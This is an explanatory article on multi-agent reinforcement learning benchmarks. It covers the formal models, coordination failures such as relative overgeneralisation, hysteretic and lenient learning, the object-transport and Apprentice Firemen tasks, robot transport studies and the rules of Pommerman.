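# Benchmark environments for multi-agent learning: how they are designed and what each one tests

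## What a multi-agent benchmark consists of

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error, each from rewards that depend on what all of them do. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, for example to control a video game character or a simulated robot. Researchers compare learning algorithms by running them in the same simulated environments, called benchmarks. A benchmark usually contains several scenarios, each a fixed task. Three well-known benchmarks are Pommerman, a game in which agents lay bombs to eliminate their enemies; object transport, in which two agents must carry one load together; and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent commands one soldier.

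### How an agent learns, and what changes in company

The designer of a learning agent specifies the goal and leaves the method to training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the loop for one agent. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. This model is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

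Q-learning is the simplest algorithm to follow by hand, and every value-based method that Amato (2024) covers in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* builds on it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

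Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, α the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward plus the discounted best estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the old estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 4.6, to 2.26. With finitely many states and actions, enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the estimates provably converge to the correct values.

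That proof assumes an environment that stays the same. A second learner breaks this assumption, because an action that once worked may fail just because the partner has changed its behavior. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018) call this the moving target problem in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A shared reward adds the credit assignment problem. If four soldiers win a battle while a fifth stands in a corner, all five receive the same reward, and the fifth learns to stand in corners.

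Learning also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. One agent with six actions has six options, but four such agents have 1,296 joint actions and ten have about 60 million. Some methods adjust a policy directly by estimating which small change would raise the reward. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite a formal result that the chance of these methods stepping in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

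### Who is rewarded with whom

The general model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀). N is the set of agents and S is the set of states. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, γ is the discount factor, and b₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. Unlike the single-agent model, each step involves a combination of actions, one per agent, and a list of rewards.

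In this basic form, all agents see the state. If each agent receives only a private observation, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. Players see the full state in Go and backgammon, but only part of it in poker and StarCraft (Samvelyan, 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*).

The reward functions alone determine whether a task is cooperative, competitive or mixed, as *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) explains. If all agents have the same reward function, the task is cooperative, and some joint policy is best for everyone. If the rewards always sum to zero, the task is competitive. Shapley proved that in the two-player case every state has a definite value, which one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. All other tasks are mixed. A mixed task still has equilibria, meaning sets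 of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, but it may have many with very different payoffs, in which case knowing that an algorithm "converged to an equilibrium" tells the reader little.

Researchers use "mixed" for two different situations. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) applies the word to two teams fighting each other. Interests coincide within each team and clash between them, so if a single controller ran each team, the game would reduce to a two-player contest with a definite value. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) applies it to individuals whose interests partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma or in a supply chain, where firms profit from working together but compete over the proceeds. Dividing these individuals into sides does not remove the conflict. A team battle can be scored by who wins, but with partly conflicting individuals,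 the benchmark's designers must first decide whether to score the total payoff, the fairness of the split or resistance to exploitation.

Two-team Pommerman is mixed in the sense that teammates cooperate against an opposing team. Labels in the literature don't reliably follow this usage. The catalogue *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* lists Pommerman as "competitive" and uses "mixed" only for environments that offer more than one type of task.

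### Teams that share a reward but not a view

Cooperative tasks with hidden information have a standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a partially observable stochastic game in which all agents have the same reward function. Amato writes it as ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states, with a probability for each starting state.
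- Aᵢ is the set of actions of agent i.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ when the team takes joint action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the single reward that the whole team receives.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action has led to a new state.
- H is the number of steps in an episode, and γ the discount factor. Most work uses only one of the two.

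A solution consists of one policy per agent, and each policy may use only that agent's own history of actions and observations.

A one-step problem from Garrido-Merchán shows how much this restriction can lower a team's score. A victim waits behind one of two doors with equal probability. Each of two rescuers gets a signal that the other cannot see and that points to the victim's door 80% of the time, then chooses a door. The pair scores 10 if both choose correctly and −10 if both choose wrongly, and loses c points if they choose different doors. When both follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split with probability 0.32, so their expected score is 6 − 0.32c. Once c exceeds 18.75, they do better to ignore the signals and agree in advance on the left door, which scores 0 on average. A central controller with access to both signals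 would never split the pair and would average 6 whatever the value of c, so the whole loss comes from the rescuers' inability to share their signals.

Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as tasks get longer. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent's policy for a three-step task must specify an action for each of 7 possible histories. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, or 16,384 pairs for a team of two. A fourth step raises the number of pairs above one billion. In the worst case, the computation needed to find an optimal solution grows roughly doubly exponentially with the number of steps, so researchers settle for learning good policies from samples.

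### Why a battle can count as cooperation

SMAC, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), is a war game, but the literature treats it as a cooperative benchmark because the learners fight an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. This AI follows hand-written rules and does not learn, so the enemy army is part of the learners' environment, like the terrain.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Mimicking To Dominate*, write the step out. Let a be the joint action of the learners, e the joint action of the enemies, and Π(e | s) the fixed probability that the enemies choose e in state s. Then

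P(s′ | s, a) = Σₑ Π(e | s) · P(s′ | s, a, e)

The sum averages over the enemies' possible actions, so their action does not appear on the left-hand side. The result is a Dec-POMDP, in which a team of learners shares a reward, receives partial observations and acts in a somewhat unpredictable world.

The step requires the enemies' policy to stay fixed. It also works for opponents with a memory, provided that the memory becomes part of the state. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this with tit-for-tat, the strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the other player's last move. The usual payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for the exploited player. The state is then the move that tit-for-tat will make next, and the best reply can be found by ordinary single-agent calculation. With a discount factor of γ =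 0.6, the best reply is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns a discounted total of 7.81, against 7.5 for steady cooperation. If the learner cannot observe the opponent's memory, the construction still holds, but the learner faces a problem with hidden information.

When the enemy is a fixed script treated as part of the environment, a high win rate measures only how well the team plays against that script. In a two-state zero-sum game that Garrido-Merchán solves by hand, one player collects 6.71 against a particular fixed opponent but can guarantee at most 4.74 against a best-responding one. If a second learning team controls the enemy army, the formula no longer applies over the course of training, and the cooperative task becomes a mixed one. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* makes this change to SMAC.

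### Three families of algorithms

A simulator can provide information during training that the agents will not have when they act. Most cooperative algorithms use it through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents learn with information from all agents but act only on local observations. The two main ways of using the central information are centralised critics and value decomposition. Independent learning does not use it.

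**Independent learning** runs a single-agent algorithm for each agent and treats the others as part of the environment. IQL uses Q-learning, and IPPO uses proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy. Neither is guaranteed to converge, though IQL often works surprisingly well in practice. Garrido-Merchán shows a typical failure in a small game where two agents each choose A, B or C. The team scores 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. A combined with B scores −20, and any other mismatch scores 0. Against a partner that is still exploring at random, A averages −3.33, B −4.67 and C 1.33. Both learners therefore drift to C and score 4 instead of the possible 10. In this failure, called relative overgeneralisation, agents settle on a safe joint action because trying for the best one is penalised when a partner errs.

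**Centralised critics** are used in actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The actor improves by using these estimates. In MAPPO and MAA2C, the critic receives the whole state during training, while each actor works from local observations. The critic is no longer needed after training. COMA, an earlier method, also uses the critic to tackle the credit problem, by comparing an agent's action with the alternatives while holding the other agents' actions constant.

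**Value decomposition** builds the team's value estimate out of one value per agent. VDN simply adds them up. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and the picks together maximise the sum. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this convenient property does not require a sum. Their algorithm, QMIX, passes the individual values Qᵢ through a neural network that may combine them in any way that satisfies

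∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX keeps the weights of its mixing network non-negative, so raising an agent's own value never lowers the team's value. Separate networks compute those weights from the full state.

Two small games from Rashid and colleagues show the limit of this condition. In the first, the team earns 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if both choose B. B is the better choice whatever the partner does, so QMIX can represent these payoffs exactly, although no sum of two individual values can. The second game changes the 0 to a 2. A is then the best response to A, while B is still the best response to B, so QMIX cannot represent these payoffs exactly either. The same is true of any task in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner is doing at that moment, including the game with the penalty of 20. Later methods in the family,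 such as QPLEX, combine the values in other ways.

### What a designer can vary

Most entries in the formal model correspond to a decision about the benchmark. The reward functions set the payoffs and how often the agents receive feedback. A reward is sparse if it stays at zero until the agents complete a long sequence of correct actions. *QMIX* (2018), the conference paper that introduced the algorithm, uses a much denser reward for StarCraft. At every step, the team is rewarded for the damage it has just dealt, scaled so that an episode yields at most 20. The observation function determines what each agent can see. The model can represent communication without additions, since a message is an action that changes what another agent observes. The starting distribution b₀ determines whether every episode starts in the same position, and the transition function includes the behavior of any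 fixed opponents.

Many benchmarks hold most of these settings constant. In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) object that algorithms are often tested only under conditions that match their assumptions, such as a fixed number of agents, a shared reward and familiar partners, so a good score is weak evidence of how an algorithm would perform under other conditions. The three benchmarks at least differ from one another on nearly every feature.

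| Feature | Pommerman (team mode) | Object transport | StarCraft battles (SMAC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Mixed: two teams of allies with opposed interests | Cooperative: a common reward for both carriers | Cooperative: a common reward for the army |
| Observation | Full or partial, depending on the setting | Varies between versions | Partial: each unit has a limited sight range |
| Communication | Optional messages between allies | No channel | No channel |
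| Reward density | Sparse: win or loss at the end | Sparse: mainly on delivery | Dense by default: damage dealt at each step |
| Starting conditions | Randomised map | Set layout | Fixed for each scenario in the original version |
| Opponents | Another team, scripted or learning | None | The game's scripted AI |

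## Tasks that fail unless agents act together: object transport

In object transport, two agents must carry an item that neither can move alone. The task tests whether agents that learn separately can make matching choices many times in a row.

A widely reused version, from *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer and Bloembergen, 2017), extends an earlier, smaller one to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The two agents start in a room and leave it one at a time. They then walk to the item and pick it up by standing in the cells directly to its left and right. At every step, each agent can stay where it is or choose left, right, up or down. The item moves one cell if both agents choose the same direction; otherwise it stays put. The agents receive their only reward when the item reaches a drop zone.

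Untrained agents rarely get that far. If both hold the item and pick among their five actions at random, they choose the same direction in 4 of the 25 combinations, or 16% of the time. (Palmer and Bloembergen give the chance of identical actions as 20%, which includes the case where both agents stay still.) The item moves about once every six steps, and since the direction is random, many moves cancel earlier ones. In open space, it needs about 100 moves, or around 625 steps, to end up a typical distance of ten cells from its start. Walls and doorways make this worse. Untrained pairs often need thousands of steps for one delivery, while a perfect pair needs 33 in the simplest layout.

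### From a small grid to pixels

The earlier version comes from Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2010), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid had only 7 by 6 cells, and each agent knew the exact position of both agents and whether either had grasped the item. The team earned 1 point whenever an agent grasped the item and 10 when the item reached its destination. The agents had to coordinate, without communicating, on who went first through a narrow passage and whether to carry the item left or right around an obstacle.

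Buşoniu and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each: ordinary Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone; team Q-learning, which stores a value for every joint action; and WoLF-PHC, which changes its policy faster when it is losing than when it is winning. All three usually performed well after 20 to 30 deliveries. Ordinary Q-learning did as well as the others with a table of 79,380 values per agent, compared with 396,900 for team Q-learning. The pairs settled on one of the equally good solutions by chance and kept to it. Adding explicit rules for choosing between these solutions to team Q-learning hardly changed the results. A task can therefore require joint action at every step and still give no advantage to algorithms designed for several agents.

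Palmer and Bloembergen made the task harder by removing the reward for grasping and replacing the list of positions with a greyscale image, in which each agent, the item and the obstacles have their own brightness. A table can't hold a value for every possible image, so each agent uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the values. The network trains on stored past steps, many of which soon become misleading because the partner changes its behavior. Agents using standard DQNs failed to coordinate in a significant number of runs, even in an enlarged copy of the 2010 layout.

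Two further layouts test more specific abilities. The first puts narrow passages between the item and the drop zone, where only a few sequences of joint moves make progress. The second has two drop zones. One zone always gives a reward of 0.8, while the other gives 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest. The second zone's average is 0.76, so it is the worse choice even though it offers the highest single reward. Palmer and Bloembergen also ran this layout with a slippery floor, on which 10% of actions had a random result, and with noise on every pixel.

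### The climbing game

In transport, a mismatch costs one step. Other joint tasks punish it far more heavily, and agents may then learn to avoid the best joint action. The standard small example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998. Two agents each make a single choice at the same moment, and both receive the number in the matching cell:

| First agent ↓ / second agent → | A | B | C |
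|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose A. Early in training, however, each agent's partner is still choosing at random. The first agent then averages −6.33 for A, −7.67 for B and 3.67 for C, while the second averages −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. C has the highest average for both, so they start by choosing C and score 5.

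With the first agent on C, the second can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B. The first can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. The improvement stops there, because the pair scores −30 if either agent tries A alone. To reach 11, both would have to switch to A in the same round.

Switching to A is worthwhile only if an agent is confident that its partner will choose A too. Suppose the second agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. For the first agent, A is worth 11p − 30(1 − p) and C is worth 6(1 − p), so A is the best choice only when p exceeds 77%. The second agent needs the first to choose A at least 73% of the time. Neither agent has a reason to choose A that often until the other does.

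This is relative overgeneralisation, the failure that Garrido-Merchán's three-action game illustrated. In that game, agents that settled on the safe action had no reason to leave it. In the climbing game, agents can move from the safe action to better payoffs in steps, but those steps end below the best payoff. A rising learning curve may therefore only show that the pair is approaching a suboptimal solution.

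*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) had agents play the game 25 times per episode. A pair that always finds the best cell collects 275, and a pair stuck on B collects 175. The study also introduced the warehouse task and a public version of Level-Based Foraging.

### Forgiving a partner's mistakes

A low reward can mean that an action is bad, or that the partner made a mistake. An agent that learns alone can't tell which. Hysteretic and lenient learning both deal with this by giving bad results less weight than good ones.

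**Hysteretic learning** uses two learning rates. A result better than expected raises the estimate at the normal rate α, and a worse one lowers it at a smaller rate β. Take the first agent in the climbing game, with a partner that chooses at random and β set to a tenth of α. Its estimate Q for A settles where the upward pull of the 11 balances the weakened downward pulls of the 0 and the −30:

11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q − 0) + (Q + 30)]

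This gives Q ≈ 6.7 for A, compared with 5.4 for C and 3.3 for B. A now has the highest estimate for the second agent as well, so the pair can reach 11. But when β is half of α, the first agent's estimate for A drops to −1.6, and C again has the highest estimate, at 4.4.

**Lenient learning** ignores bad results often at first and rarely later. Each combination of state and action has a temperature T, which starts high and falls with every visit. The agent ignores a result that would lower its estimate with probability

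l = 1 − e^(−K·T)

where K is a constant. With K = 2 and T = 1, it ignores 86% of such results. By the time T has fallen to 0.1, it ignores only 18%, and its estimates move towards true averages.

For large tasks, Palmer and Bloembergen changed how the temperatures fall. An agent visits the opening steps of a task most often, so their temperatures would otherwise drop first, long before any reward from the end of the task has influenced their values. The new schedule cools the last steps of an episode quickly and the early steps slowly, so the agent learns accurate values near the drop zone while it remains optimistic about the steps that lead there. The researchers also tied exploration to temperature, so that agents try more random actions in states they know less well.

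### What forgiveness achieves in transport

Palmer and Bloembergen first tested layouts with a fixed reward, using training runs of 5,000 episodes. The table gives the average number of steps per delivery in the last 100 episodes.

| Learner | Original layout | Narrow passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, β = 0.5α | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Hysteretic, β = 0.6α | 36.1 | 704.9 |
| Lenient, older cooling method | 36.9 | 376.2 |
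| Lenient, new cooling schedule | 36.8 | 45.7 |

These four learners perform about equally in the original layout but differ more when it has narrow passages. Under the older cooling method, temperatures around the item and the passages fell sharply within the first 100 episodes, and the agents stopped being lenient before they had learned to get through. A small change in β had a similarly large effect. The best hysteretic learner matched the best lenient one with fewer training steps, about 1.6 million per run compared with 2.1 million. The simpler hysteretic method is therefore the better choice as long as rewards are fixed.

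The layout with two drop zones reverses this, because an optimistic learner gives too much weight to the occasional reward of 1. With β at 0.7 of α, its estimate for the second zone settles at about 0.81, slightly above the better zone's 0.8. It ranks the zones correctly only if β is above 0.75 of α. But Palmer and Bloembergen had found that agents with β above 0.7 often failed to coordinate, so a single fixed β is unlikely to allow both coordination and the correct ranking.

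The results fit this calculation. Over 40 runs per method, hysteretic agents with β set to 0.7α learned to use the better zone in 42.5% of runs. Agents that raised β to 0.9α towards the end of each episode did so in 77.5% of runs. At that value of β, the estimate for the second zone would settle at 0.78. Lenient agents reached 75% with ordinary exploration and 100% with temperature-based exploration at its best settings.

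That last figure somewhat overstates the lenient method's advantage, because the method was tuned more. Palmer and Bloembergen tried 27 combinations of three settings on this same task, then adjusted a fourth setting for one of the best. They gave the hysteretic learner only one value of β, chosen from its results with fixed rewards. Less lenient combinations did much worse, and adjusting the fourth setting added about 1.7 million steps per run. With pixel noise, the lenient agents converged on the worse zone, because they looked up temperatures by exact image and no noisy image ever recurs. Once a second network grouped similar images, 97.5% of runs ended at the better zone.

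Leniency deliberately adds optimism, but Q-learning is already somewhat optimistic because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which tends to select one that is too high. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with N agents, |A| actions each and independent, normally distributed errors of size σ, this bias is at most σ√(2N ln|A|), so the bound grows with the square root of the number of agents. To reduce the bias, QSIM replaces the maximum with a weighted average over similar joint actions. Its tests include the climbing game. An agent needs enough optimism to tolerate its partner's errors, but more than that leads it to overrate lucky outcomes.

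Later researchers kept using the transport task as a test. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced networks that learn a range of possible returns for each action, where a standard network learns only the average. These networks and the lenient network both solved the task consistently, but the new ones needed less experience. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) made the task harder again by varying the random rewards, including rewards that occur rarely. It compared lenient and hysteretic networks with models of human memory, which estimate an action's value from stored experiences and favour the recent and frequent ones. The memory models learned faster and coordinated better. The differences between algorithms therefore continued to come mainly from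 the random rewards, and much less from the carrying.

### The Apprentice Firemen game

The Apprentice Firemen game, from *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018), combines the climbing game's penalties for mismatched choices with the many steps of object transport. The climbing game lasts a single step, and transport barely penalizes mismatches. In Apprentice Firemen, two agents on a grid must put out a fire. On the way, each picks up one piece of equipment and keeps it for the rest of the episode. They receive a reward only when both stand next to the fire, which ends the episode.

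The three types of equipment correspond to the three actions in the climbing game. The agents earn 0.8 if they bring two explosive devices (A), 0.6 for two fire extinguishers (B) and 0.4 for two fire blankets (C). If one brings an explosive and the other an extinguisher, they lose 1 point because debris hits the agent with the extinguisher. An explosive and a blanket earn them 0 because the blanket protects its holder. If the first agent brings an extinguisher and the second a blanket, they earn 0.5. As in the climbing game, the agents can move from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6 by changing one choice at a time, but neither can then reach 0.8 by changing its choice alone. During development, agents with mismatched equipment learned to postpone the penalty by staying away from the fire. The researchers therefore added a limit of 10,000 steps, after which both agents lose 1 point.

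The game combines four causes of failure:

- Relative overgeneralisation makes the blanket look best at first.
- Random rewards can make a worse choice look better. In one version, two extinguishers earn 1 on 60% of occasions and 0 otherwise.
- Exploration by one agent spoils the other's experience. If each of n agents acts at random with probability ε, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For two agents at ε = 5%, that is almost 10% of steps.
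- Each agent also faces the moving target problem.

Palmer and colleagues designed two layouts to find out whether seeing the partner helps. In one, both agents collect their equipment in a shared area, so the later one can see what the earlier one took and match it. In the other, they choose in separate rooms and each sees only the 13 by 13 cells around it, so each chooses without knowing what the other took, as in the climbing game. The researchers ran every algorithm 30 times in each layout, for 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 for lenient agents. They repeated the second layout with ten civilians who wander about and block the way.

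With fixed rewards, lenient agents and hysteretic agents with β at half of α mostly chose the explosives. Hysteretic agents with β at 0.9 of α, which lower their value estimates almost as fast as they raise them, tended to choose the blankets when there were no civilians. When rewards were random, the hysteretic agents with the lower β tended to choose worse equipment. Lenient agents did better, but they struggled in separate rooms when every outcome was random, and had limited success when civilians were present.

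Seeing the partner helped in most settings. When β was 0.7 or 0.9 of α, many runs reached the best outcome in the shared area, but only two did in separate rooms. However, lenient agents reached it more often in separate rooms when rewards were fixed or only partly random. Agents also did not always adapt to their partners. When Palmer and colleagues paired agents from different training runs, only half of those used to choosing extinguishers switched to explosives to match a partner that had taken them.

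The researchers' own algorithm, NUI-DDQN, filters out episodes that look like mismatches. For each piece of equipment, it records the range of total rewards that coordinated episodes produce, and it leaves episodes below this range out of the training memory. A mismatch penalty of −1 then no longer lowers the estimated value of the explosive, but low rewards due to ordinary chance still count. The algorithm mostly reached the best outcome in every setting, although a couple of runs failed in separate rooms with fully random rewards. However, the program gave the algorithm each agent's choice of equipment, which identified the decision that mattered. Without this information, an agent would first have to discover which decision was crucial.

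### When agents can earn points alone

In object transport, the rules prevent any agent from finishing the task alone. Many other cooperative benchmarks don't guarantee this, because a shared reward does not by itself force agents to help each other. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) presents a way to check whether a layout requires cooperation, using a grid game with lasers. A beam kills any agent of another colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it so that its partner can pass. The method translates each layout into a logical formula, and a solver searches for a way to finish within a set number of steps without any agent shielding another. If the solver proves that none exists, the layout requires cooperation within that limit.

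Five algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO, were trained on 500 small layouts with two agents and one laser, then tested on 500 new ones. Both agents reached the exit in 70.2% of episodes where cooperation was optional, but in 0.1% of episodes where it was required.

The usual score hid much of this failure. Agents earned 1 point for each exit and a bonus point if both got out, so an agent could gain points by leaving its partner behind. On layouts that required cooperation, MAPPO got 43.6% of agents to the exit, but exactly one agent escaped in 86.7% of its episodes and both escaped in only 0.2%. Molinghen and colleagues may have encouraged this by tuning every algorithm for the share of agents that escaped, because joint success was too rare to tune for. The experiment also doesn't show whether longer training or better exploration would have helped.

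The same question applies to the reward for grasping in the 2010 transport task, which one agent can earn alone. This reward did no visible harm, because an agent could grasp the item only once per trial and the reward for delivery was ten times as large. Palmer and Bloembergen's version avoids the problem by rewarding only delivery.

### Transport with real robots

On the grid, an item can't slip, tilt or fall. Robots have to prevent all of this by controlling the force they apply. Through that force, a robot can also feel which way its partner is pulling while the movement is still under way, whereas two grid agents that choose different directions observe only that the item has not moved.

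*PAINT* (2026) builds its training reward on this signal. A legged robot carries a load with a partner and receives

r = exp(−‖F/B − v‖² / σ)

where F is the horizontal force on the load, v the robot's own velocity, B a constant that converts force into speed, and σ a constant that sets how strict the reward is. The reward is 1 when the robot moves exactly as the force suggests, and it falls to 0.37 when the squared mismatch equals σ. A separate penalty applies when the load leaves a safe range of heights. The tests include stairs, gravel and different loads, both in simulation and with real robots.

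In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025), four-legged robots have to move an object that they can't grip. They press pads against its sides, lift it together and carry it. If one robot pushes too weakly, the object falls. There is no central controller, so each robot has to keep contact, regulate its own force and stay in time with the others. However, a separate planner gives each robot its contact point, a shared start signal and the velocity at which the load should move. The robots therefore avoid the main difficulty on the grid, which is agreeing on a direction.

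Human partners add another source of variation. *Cognition to Control* (2026) tests a humanoid robot that carries objects with a person in nine scenarios, including a narrow gate, an S-shaped path and very long loads. Dropping the load or losing the grip counts as failure. The learned policy makes two decisions per second, and a separate controller adjusts the robot's body 100 times per second. When the pair had to pivot a long object, the complete system succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and took 81 seconds.

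Other projects study one part of the task. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) studies how robots position themselves under an irregular, unevenly weighted object before they move it. *DeReCo* (2026) covers grasping and lifting objects of different kinds. *Task-priority Intermediated Hierarchical Distributed Policies* (2024) varies the number of robots and objects between training and testing, whereas the grid task always has two agents and one item. These projects use different robots, loads and measures of success, so their results can't be used to rank learning algorithms the way runs on a shared grid can.

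## Pommerman: allies and enemies on one board

In object transport, a pair has no opponents, so it can fail only through its own mistakes. Pommerman puts two allies on the same board as two enemies. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) modelled the environment on Bomberman, a 1983 console game in which players blast their way through a maze and try to catch each other in the explosions.

### The rules

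Each game uses a new random board of 11 by 11 squares, with an agent in each corner. In team games, allies start in diagonally opposite corners. Some squares are open passages, some contain indestructible rigid walls, and some contain wooden walls that bombs can destroy. Wooden walls initially block every route between the agents, but the generator ensures that a route exists once they are gone.

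All four agents act at the same time. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, move up, down, left or right, or lay a bomb. Each agent starts with ammunition for one bomb, which it gets back when the bomb explodes ten steps later. The flames spread along the bomb's row and column and last for two steps. They destroy wooden walls, agents and power-ups, and set off any other bomb they reach.

Half of the wooden walls hide one of three power-ups:

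- An extra bomb raises the agent's ammunition by one.
- Increased range makes the flames of its bombs reach one square further.
- The ability to kick lets it push a bomb by walking into it. The bomb then slides one square per step until it meets a wall, a player or another bomb.

Some of the first trained agents laid bombs and kicked them at their opponents, a tactic the designers had not seen even novice humans try.

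A free-for-all game ends when at most one agent is alive, and a team game ends when both members of a team are dead. A team therefore wins even if only one of its members survives. If neither side has won after 800 steps, the game is a tie. In contests, the organisers replay a tied game. If the replay also ties, they switch to a version in which the board shrinks during the game.

### What an agent observes

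The agent receives a list of whole numbers, which requires far less computation than an image. The list contains:

- the contents of all 121 squares, with a special value for squares hidden by fog
- the agent's own position, ammunition, blast strength and ability to kick
- the identity of its teammate, if it has one, and of its enemies
- the blast strength and remaining time of every bomb in view
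- in variants with messages, the two words that its teammate sent in the previous step

In the partly hidden variants that Resnick and colleagues describe, an agent sees a window of 5 by 5 squares around itself, or 25 of the board's 121 squares. The contest version used a larger window. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, who entered the 2018 team contest, report in *Skynet* (2019) that an agent saw four squares in every direction, which makes a window of 9 by 9, or up to 81 squares. From the middle of the board, an agent sees about two thirds of the squares with the larger window and about a fifth with the smaller one. Near the edge, part of the window lies outside the board, so an agent in a corner sees only 25 squares even with the larger window.

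Even without fog, agents can't see the power-ups inside the walls or those that other players have collected. In the foggy variants, an agent generally can't tell who laid a bomb that explodes, so it may see an enemy die without knowing whether its ally, the other enemy or the victim itself was responsible.

### Four ways to play

Pommerman's official code repository, MultiAgentLearning's *Playground*, lists three contest variants. In free-for-all, each agent plays for itself and sees the whole board. In the team variant, two teams of two compete, and each agent sees only part of the board and can't send messages. Team Radio has the same teams, but each agent can send its teammate two words per step from a dictionary of eight.

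Free-for-all matters to theory because it does not reduce to a two-player game, so Shapley's guaranteed value does not apply. With three independent opponents, an agent's prospects also depend on whom each opponent attacks. An agent that would beat any one opponent alone can still lose if two attack it at once, even if they have not agreed to do so.

Pommerman's *Rules and Submission* forbids teammates from sharing a controller, which would turn the team variant into a two-player game, and anyone who finds a way to share one risks disqualification. Allies must therefore coordinate while each sees a different part of the board. The Team Radio variant also tests whether they can choose useful messages to send each other.

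The rules include another variant, Team Random, in which a participant submits a single agent. This would test whether an agent can cooperate with a teammate it has never met, a problem Resnick and colleagues considered underexplored. None of the three contests held in 2018 and 2019 used this variant.

### Why the designers chose this game

Resnick and colleagues argued that contests in Go and poker had driven progress on two-player games, while research on three or more players had no agreed benchmark. They wanted a game that people understand quickly and enjoy watching, that connects easily to research software, and that is not too hard for current methods. They scored 16 games from 1 to 5 on how intuitive, how enjoyable and how easy to integrate they are. They gave their own game, Pommerman, scores of 5, 4 and 5, a total that only the card game Coup matched. StarCraft II received 3, 5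 and 5. They acknowledged that the scores for intuitiveness and enjoyment were subjective.

Its closest relative was RoboCup soccer, a competition that began in 1997 and has eleven agents on each side. Pommerman differs in five ways:

- It includes an explicit communication channel.
- It leaves out sensor data, which makes it less useful for robotics but simplifies the study of strategy.
- Its actions and observations are discrete and few, whereas those in RoboCup are continuous.
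- Teams have two members by default, which helps research on learned communication, because training becomes difficult with more agents.
- Its free-for-all variant is not a contest between two sides.

The designers said the middle three differences could be advantages or disadvantages, depending on the research goal. They also observed that multi-agent deep learning researchers had mostly ignored RoboCup and built small tasks for single papers. They hoped a simpler game would bring these researchers together.

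### Why planning is hard

An agent that knows the rules can plan with tree search, the method behind strong chess programs. It simulates its possible actions and the replies to them, then compares the results. In Pommerman, the four agents have 1,296 joint actions per step, which makes about 1.7 million possible sequences in two steps and about 10³¹ in ten. The search must look at least ten steps ahead to be useful, because a bomb takes ten steps to explode and a shallower search would miss the explosion. In contests, an agent has 100 milliseconds to choose each move and stands still for that step if it takes longer.

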